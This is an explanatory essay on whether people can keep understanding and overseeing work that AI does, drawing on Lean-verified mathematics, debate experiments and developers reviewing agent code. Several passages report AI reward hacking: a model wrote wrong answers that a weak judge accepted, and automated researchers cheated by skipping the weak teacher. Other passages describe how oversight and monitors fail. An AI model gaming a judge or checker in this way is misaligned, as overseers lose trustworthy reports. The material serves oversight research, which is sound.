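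A town could do this for its waterworks by giving people some of the real work. Suppose the control room has one post that must be staffed day and night, and people take it over from the AI one day in ten. That comes to about 218 hours a quarter, enough for three operators to meet the reactor minimum of 60 hours each. The AI could step in on those days if an operator made a dangerous mistake. The town would have to accept slightly worse service, which the buyers in premise 1 wouldn't choose to do.

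Training the trainers is harder. An operator whose licence has lapsed can return after 40 hours under another operator's supervision, but if every licence lapsed, nobody would be left to supervise. It would also be harder to improve the training. A draft rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a method that starts by analysing the job and ends by revising the course according to how trained people perform in it. If nobody did the job, the instructors would know only how their students performed in the simulator. After a generation, the instructors themselves might have operated only a simulator.

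Three operators who regularly ran the waterworks would largely solve this problem, because they could teach others and find out where the simulator was wrong. Engineers could also compare the simulator's predictions with the plant's records, including records of faults the AI had handled. This would work best for a plant that behaves similarly from year to year.

It would be much harder to do the same for scientists, engineers who design new systems, or the council members who vote on the aquifer. Nobody has a list of 27 exercises that covers good judgement about a water source, and a town makes such a decision perhaps once in a generation. Trainers could use old decisions from many towns, showing students only what the council knew at the time and then how the plan turned out. Students would get feedback in an afternoon rather than after forty years. But people would have to understand each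 plan well enough to explain why it had succeeded or failed, and there might be few recent plans like that if AI had been making them.

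## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that are checked before they are understood

Mathematicians faced a similar shortage of explanations in 2026, when AI solved several of their most famous problems faster than anyone could explain the solutions. Mathematics is the nearest real example of a field where AI does the hardest work. Unlike the town council, mathematicians have an easy and almost perfect way to check the results, so their field is a good test of premise 3, which says that people can't check work they don't understand. It also offers early evidence on premise 2, which is about what happens to understanding when AI does the work.

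### How a computer certifies a proof

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from a definition, a basic assumption or an earlier step. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as $2a$ and $2b$. Their sum is $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$, which is also twice a whole number. A human reader accepts that equation without thinking about it. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the proof has to include the rule of arithmetic that justifies the equation, and a small program called the kernel checks that the rule applies. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

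Whoever runs the kernel doesn't need to know why the proof works or who wrote it. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

Checking a proof this way does depend on Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI became very good at finding bugs in the kernel in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers already advised people to run several independent checkers, since a false proof that gets past one would probably not get past the others. They encouraged people to write more checkers, and Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote one under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a false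 theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), warns that this guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software running the checker has no relevant bugs.

Lean's official kernel checked Claude's proof about the new checker, and anyone can also run the older checkers. Having an AI write the checker for AI-written proofs is therefore less circular than it may sound, because the checking ultimately relies on a few programs and the theorem's statement, all of which people can examine.

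### What Lean can't certify

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a proof of a statement is valid, but not that the statement is the one people intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A short Lean statement that seems to express the theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

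People would notice that mistake when every attempted proof failed. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both above and below 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

An expert can spot such a mistake in a few lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands. Formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's main library, Mathlib, which human experts check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. The post says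 that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI managed to prove it.

That evidence can catch only some mistakes. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a faulty definition put something extra on the list, the theorem would be weaker than people thought, and its proof would still pass the check.

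In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large library of formal mathematics but warn that building it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, thousands of later theorems could rest on a definition that no human had read.

### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The AI proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page text with 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. Tristan Buckmaster had spent a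 year on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. He called the result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*), referring to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao signed and posted on his blog. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the new ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions before anyone has picked out the new ideas. The medallists fear that these ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians choose to develop them. They expect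 other professions to face the same problem, because years of training used to give people understanding as well as a finished product. Over 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he supports one of its main points with a story from when he was about 11. While trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he took the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that for $n$th powers the process always ends in the constant $n!$, here $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$. This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject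 much better when teachers later covered it because he had already played with it.

He objects that the declaration makes understanding the goal and problem-solving only a means. Some mathematicians have always felt the opposite, and he doesn't want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. This matters for premise 4 because even the people closest to the loss disagree about what they are losing. Someone who wanted to understand fluids could still study the AI's proof, but someone who wanted to solve the problem themselves would be too late.

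On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge developed the proof with Claude, and AI wrote its 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers in different programming languages, including the one Claude wrote, accepted the proof. None of these checks required anyone to know how the proof worked.

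On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete human explanation. Someone who read one line of the code every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about sixteen years to finish, and would not necessarily understand it.

### Whether a certificate is enough for the prize

Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) accepts that Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and calls this a moment of "enormous historic significance". It expects that getting from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less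 developed, but says their principles remain valid. Those principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

The institute never says outright in its statement that a Lean certificate is not enough. But if it requires human understanding, a proof that only computers have checked doesn't yet qualify, however certain it is. The institute can wait because only a prize depends on its decision, but a company that wanted to use a certified result in a product would have no such reason to wait until someone understood it.

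### Where proofs pile up

Tao had warned of this situation in August, three weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible and shows why it isn't enough. Some solutions are wrong, so people also want them checked. People may be unable to follow a checked proof, so they want it explained as well. Even a clear explanation adds little if no other mathematician uses it. The result is a five-stage pipeline.

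| Stage | What has to happen | How much AI can speed it up, according to Tao |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Someone or something finds a proof | A great deal |
| Verify | A person or a program confirms that it is correct | A great deal, with Lean and similar languages |
| Communicate | Somebody writes an account that others can follow | Mixed so far, but likely to improve |
| Digest | Other mathematicians work through it, accept it and use it | Only indirectly, because this depends on people outside the project |
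| Make canonical | The result gets its best proof and a place in the textbooks | Least of all |

When one stage speeds up and the next doesn't, proofs pile up between them. Suppose AI proves 100 important theorems a year and Lean certifies them all, while people write up 40, work through 15 of those, and put 5 of those in textbooks. After ten years there would be 1,000 certified theorems. 600 would have no readable account, 250 would have one that nobody had worked through, 100 would have been worked through but not put in a textbook, and 50 would be in one. A faster proof checker wouldn't reduce this backlog.

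The first large backlog began on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, though a hasty reader could easily assume that the code covered everything. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the basic tests on many of the rest, although nothing prevented it. A lack of human attention was therefore already delaying proofs at the verification stage, where AI helps most.

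Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the release a watershed with some tremendous ideas but the papers "atrociously written". AI can write better than this. In a test from earlier in the year that Tao describes, experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one AI system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

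Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. A text that makes every step look equally easy can be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Human writers tend to slow down where they struggled, adding an unusually careful step or an apology, which shows the reader where to pay attention. As a student, Tao worked through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, covering them with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

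He therefore suggests that mathematicians should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has certified that it is correct. His suggestion follows a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to meet, and that their success depends on whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

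### Whether unexplained truths are a loss

Gamburd thinks the loss goes far beyond one profession. To Enlightenment thinkers, mathematics showed that people could know things without relying on authority, because anyone patient enough could follow a proof and see why the theorem was true. Gamburd ranks proofs by how much of each one people have followed. In 1976, a computer checked nearly two thousand cases to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In 2014, a proof checker confirmed Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to pack spheres. For both proofs, people had devised the strategy and could explain it.

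AI contributed more to the Navier–Stokes proof, where it put the strategy together, though from a research programme that people had begun. People can presumably still read that proof. Gamburd worries more about proofs so tangled that nobody could understand them in a lifetime, and expects AI to produce them soon. Developers train AI on mathematics by rewarding proofs that pass the checker, whether or not a person could read them.

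The point about authority is less convincing than the one about understanding. Someone who runs a proof checker takes less on trust than someone who believes a journal's referees, but running the checker takes equipment. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even with such a machine, a person learns only that the theorem is true.

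Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is often good enough to confirm a result without understanding it. In a response that Proofs and Prompts published, Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and welcomes useful truths that people can confirm but not understand. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen also points out that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, yet nobody regrets that satellites have made it easy.

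The longitude example doesn't quite fit, because engineers understand how satellite navigation works. The argument from existing practice is stronger. Mathematicians had already proved that many results hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The new proof established all of those results at once, without anyone having to understand it first.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that people can separate answers from reasons for long, because without crucial understanding they can't work out what they need to know. The Riemann hypothesis is an example too. Those conditional results existed because mathematicians understood what would follow from a proof long before anyone had one. Calegari similarly argues that even if AI had settled every conjecture in the Langlands program, a vast set linking different parts of mathematics, it would no more have "solved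 number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. So Nguyen is right that people can use an answer without understanding its proof, but they still need understanding to choose the next question.

Gamburd also reports that the mathematician Peter Sarnak expects an AI to fail if it is given no outside data or theory and asked whether a deep conjecture that people have since proved is true. Sarnak's reason is that the known proof relies on theories that people built to understand and communicate ideas. The proofs of 2026 can't test this prediction, because the AI systems had learned from human mathematics and Alpöge's code builds on Mathlib. If Sarnak is right, AI's progress could slow once people stopped developing theories, unless AI learned to develop them itself.

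### Whether understanding catches up

A more hopeful view is that people will understand these proofs after computers have certified them. The Clay Institute looks forward to the insights that the struggle with the Riemann proof will bring, and Nguyen expects that many mathematicians may need to work together to interpret what AI produces. Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, imagines AI explaining its own proofs in as much or as little detail as anyone wants.

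Even a short result can be easier to check than to understand. In July, Anthropic's AI disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge announced in a tweet, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can reverse it. A person can confirm the counterexample by calculating the determinant and then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. This check shows that the conjecture is false, but not how anyone could have thought of the map, and Tao set out to understand the result.

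The Navier–Stokes proof is much longer, but mathematicians had a head start. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building similar breakdowns by hand for simpler fluid equations. In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster took that approach further with AI, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call, Gamburd reports. By December, the Clay Institute was pleased with progress in understanding the Navier–Stokes claims, though it gave no details.

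The Riemann proof was only two weeks old at that point, too soon to expect much. It will be the most informative of the three because it is neither short nor, as far as anyone has explained, close to an approach people had already mastered. If a few specialists can lecture on it within a couple of years, that would be good evidence that people can eventually understand even proofs written by AI. If they still have only the certificate by then, Gamburd's fear will look more reasonable.

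Even a quick success would depend on people who learned mathematics before AI could do it for them. Gowers asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect more slowly, if people no longer see a reason to spend years becoming experts. In a decade or two, there could be a vastly larger literature and no community that understands it. His concern is an example of premises 2 and 5 in mathematics.

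As a remedy, he would give most of the credit for an important problem solved by AI to the person who works out how to explain the solution, rather than the person who got the AI to solve it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly wants universities to reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded new proofs. M. Levent Doğan, in the other response to the declaration, observes that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for output, so they can hardly object when machines are good at producing it. Rewarding explanations would help with the decline in shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues model, because mathematicians would have a reason to produce them even when AI solves every problem.

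Universities can do this without the AI companies' cooperation because, as Calegari points out, mathematicians decide whom to hire and how to train students. Gowers is unsure how long it would work. He sees no clear reason why a future AI couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader, in which case mathematicians would not be needed even to explain proofs. People might still learn mathematics from such books, but he would miss mathematics as a shared activity.

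### Checking without understanding

The Riemann certificate is a counterexample to the broadest reading of premise 3. People established that 17 million lines of reasoning were correct without following them. But number theorists still had to understand the hypothesis to vet its formal statement, and programmers had to know how a kernel can go wrong. If those people retired and nobody replaced them, computers could still produce certificates, but no one could tell whether a new theorem's formal statement matched its title.

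Premise 3 also covers directing work, where it is more plausible. Lean can't determine which theorem is worth proving or which definition captures an idea. AI may become good at both judgments, but people who relied on it for them would be letting it choose their goals as well as how to reach them.

The evidence for premise 2 covers only a few months and does not yet show that mathematicians have forgotten anything. But a new proof no longer shows that somebody understands it. Gamburd points out that publishing a proof used to announce a result, identify who found it and demonstrate understanding, all at once. Now people have to develop that understanding separately, as in Yao's example of the student essay, and they may not bother if they only need the result.

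Mathematics is also the easiest field in which to oversee work without understanding it. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so the AI couldn't replace it with an easier question without people noticing. Each step of a proof either follows from the rules or doesn't, strangers can repeat the check on their own machines, and nobody is harmed while they do. The aquifer plan has none of these advantages. A computer could prove that a model of the aquifer never runs dry, but someone would still have to judge whether the model matches the real aquifer under the town.

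## Whether people can oversee work they could not do themselves

Nobody can run a proof checker on a benefits policy or a plan to pump water from an aquifer. Defenders of delegation reply that people can still judge such work, because checking something is usually easier than doing it. If they are right, premise 3 fails well beyond mathematics, and the townspeople could still oversee a water system after forgetting how to plan one.

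### When checking is easier than doing

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing by each prime number in turn, and would fail 22 times before finding that 83 works. Someone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication, without knowing how to search for factors. The difference in effort grows as the number gets longer. Many ordinary jobs are similar. For example, people who couldn't build a pump can see whether one works.

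Now suppose the AI says that a number has no such factors. One multiplication can't confirm this, because the claim covers every pair of numbers that might have worked. Overseers often have to judge claims like this, for instance that a program has no security holes or that the town has no better source of water.

Checking is also little help if the result comes too late to act on, as with the forty-year aquifer plan, or if people disagree about the goal. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where success depends on preference and somebody has to keep telling the AI what they want. If half the town wants cheap water and the other half wants a healthy river, no test can show which plan is correct.

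*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists recover from such errors because they can keep testing their ideas, but a town can't test competing forecasts about its aquifer by draining it several times.

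### Letting two AIs argue

Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to make difficult work checkable. Their best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right.

Suppose one AI says that replacing 1,000 pipes will cost $4 million, and another says the total is wrong. The first AI has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the second AI picks that half and the first splits it again. After about ten rounds, they disagree about the price of a single pipe. The judge only has to look up that price and check that each pair of subtotals adds up. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), theorists have proved that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle questions in a class called PSPACE. This class is thought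 to include problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

Arguments about policy rarely split so neatly, so researchers have tested debate in practice. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gain came from debaters finding relevant passages, rather than from judges getting better at checking. The town council, by contrast, can read the whole aquifer plan but can't tell whether it is any good.

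A more recent test is closer to the council's position. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on subjects most of them knew little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy didn't improve.

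Guessing would have scored 50%, so 58% is far from reliable oversight. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the subject. The debates therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges were still wrong about two times in five. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 46% to 65%.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI typically review one model's answer rather than a debate. They are in much the same position as the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment who heard from a single AI and did not improve. The same 2026 paper describes an earlier experiment in which many of the human judges' mistakes arose because a lone adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

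### When the judge is also an AI

A weaker AI would be a cheaper judge than a person, but the results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues had strong models solve programming and logic problems, then asked weaker models whether the answers were right. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking of their own when they were given a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

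A harder test is whether a judge stays reliable while an AI is being trained on its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model's accuracy soon fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept, which researchers call reward hacking.

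Kenton and colleagues then also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is the more useful result because people without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

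In early runs, though, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. A 150-word limit solved this but left the critic less room to explain its criticisms. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers. Without an answer key, they might have taken the critic's wins as a sign that it was finding real mistakes.

Debate may also work less well as AI improves. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

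### Delegating the research on oversight

AI companies are starting to give this research to AI as well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI more capable than they are. The experiment measures how much of the strong model's potential the weak teacher brings out:

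$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's best possible score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80%, and training gets it to 75%, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent another five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks it had not been developed for. But it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system.

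Some of the AI researchers also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic's researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. They could do this without being better than Claude at inventing methods, but they had to know that the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher, so a high score achieved without the teacher was worthless.

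In this experiment, humans chose the problem, designed the score and inspected the methods. Anthropic expects designing such evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. It also warns that AI could eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a 2026 paper on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

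### How developers review an agent's code

Software developers already oversee more work than they can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting AI agents. At ten seconds a line, reading 15,000 lines would take about 42 hours.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 about how they oversaw AI agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits on what it could touch, planned the task with it, and broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, but found this harder than reviewing their own code. One said of the agent's code,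 "my understanding of it is very surface level." If they asked for a correction, they often felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

To save time, they relied on four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Treating code as correct if it passes its tests | The tests may miss what the user needed, and the agent may have written them |
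| Skimming summaries, diagrams and lists of changes | Small errors are easy to miss, and a summary can leave them out |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer is least able to spot a mistake there |

The last shortcut is the most relevant to premise 3. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another developer, who worked on a larger system, approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. They had to answer questions about it in meetings, so they had a reason to understand the code even when it passed its tests.

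Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and all used agents regularly, so other people may do worse. The agents have also improved since then, which reduces some errors but lets developers hand over longer tasks that are harder to review. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users and found that 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code.

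### How overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in several ways. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people can develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias can lead them to accept wrong suggestions. And because they are watching instead of working, they can lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies, and have to regain it when something goes wrong.

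Developers could unintentionally make oversight harder. If a company trains its agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make mistakes harder to notice, so users' approval becomes an even poorer guide to quality.

The evidence on attention, including the studies of pilots, is strong, but the evidence that overseeing AI agents erodes skill over months or years is much thinner. Mitchell and colleagues collected no new data, and the essay study with brain recordings that they cite has serious flaws. Critics might also expect people to adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorize. Adaptation seems plausible where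 mistakes show up quickly, because seeing mistakes teaches people when to be suspicious.

Many of the proposed remedies are practical. Overseers could write down their own view before seeing the AI's answer, so that it doesn't anchor them. An agent could submit a finished piece of work for one careful review instead of asking for dozens of approvals. Employers could rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the output, and stop rewarding them for speed.

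Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work, much as Gan and Gan propose for testing teams without their checker. But someone has to know enough to invent realistic errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

Even an alert overseer can make results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The largest analysis it cites covers 106 experiments, most of them with older and simpler systems, and its results vary widely. Still, someone who is less accurate than an AI will do harm by overruling it at random.

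An overseer can be useful without improving every decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either the person or the system could alone. The last is the most demanding. A town might reasonably keep someone who can take over the water pumps in an emergency, even if that person should leave the chlorine dose to the AI on an ordinary day.

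### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides this duty between the provider that supplies a system and the deployer that uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, spotting anomalies, overriding its outputs and stopping it in a safe state. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend it if certain serious risks arise.

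Gardhouse and colleagues identify a gap between the two articles. A provider can meet its duty by telling deployers which oversight measures to put in place, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to adopt them. They also doubt that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, or that its actions can always be reversed.

Unlike the rules for reactor operators, neither article requires overseers to practise the underlying work or to pass a test of whether they catch errors. The articles also don't limit how many systems one person can oversee. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can supervise without too much fatigue or too many mistakes, but don't give a number. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret "competence".

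Legal duties can also give false reassurance. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were largely unable to do the checking the policies relied on. He argued that such policies could make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and that agencies should have to show evidence that their oversight works before using an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it.

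### When AI checks AI

If people can't read all the work, they can have other AI systems review it. Ferris and Bonilla studied an operator who did this for a healthcare practice. The operator had no formal training in software engineering but used AI agents to build and run a platform for scheduling, payroll and clinical notes. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from several companies for independent advice. The operator approved every change before it reached the live system.

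This worked well for things the operator could try out, such as a booking page. The clearest failures were in things the operator couldn't see. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had run, but not that there was a usable backup. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. If 20 of 100 checks produced no result and 76 of the remaining 80 passed, it would show 95%, although only 76 of the original 100 were known to have passed. In the worst case, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice.

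The operator therefore began to test the checks by deliberately causing a fault and seeing whether the right alarm went off. This takes much less knowledge than writing the software, but the operator still had to know what each check looked at, what a pass showed, and what the system would do in response. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that adding reviewers moved part of the oversight problem instead of removing it. Their single case can't establish that the platform was secure or that other people could manage the same way.

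Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same 4% of errors, at least 40 in a thousand get through, no matter how many reviewers with the same blind spot are added. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt safer when two agents agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence if both agents learned from similar data, and in the healthcare case the writing and reviewing agents came from the same family of models.

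Bowkis and colleagues think this problem could undermine a leading plan for making advanced AI safe. Under the plan, people confirm that one generation of AI isn't secretly working against them, then use it to help assess the next, which helps assess the one after that. People would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing its results, more like a funding body. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go wrong even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer could also mistake thousands of studies that share a hidden assumption for independent pieces of evidence.

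As in mathematics, people can sometimes oversee work they couldn't do themselves. Anthropic's researchers caught cheating by AI systems that had outperformed them, and the healthcare operator supervised software they couldn't have written alone. But in both cases people understood what the work was for and what would count as failure, and they had some evidence that didn't depend on the AI's report.

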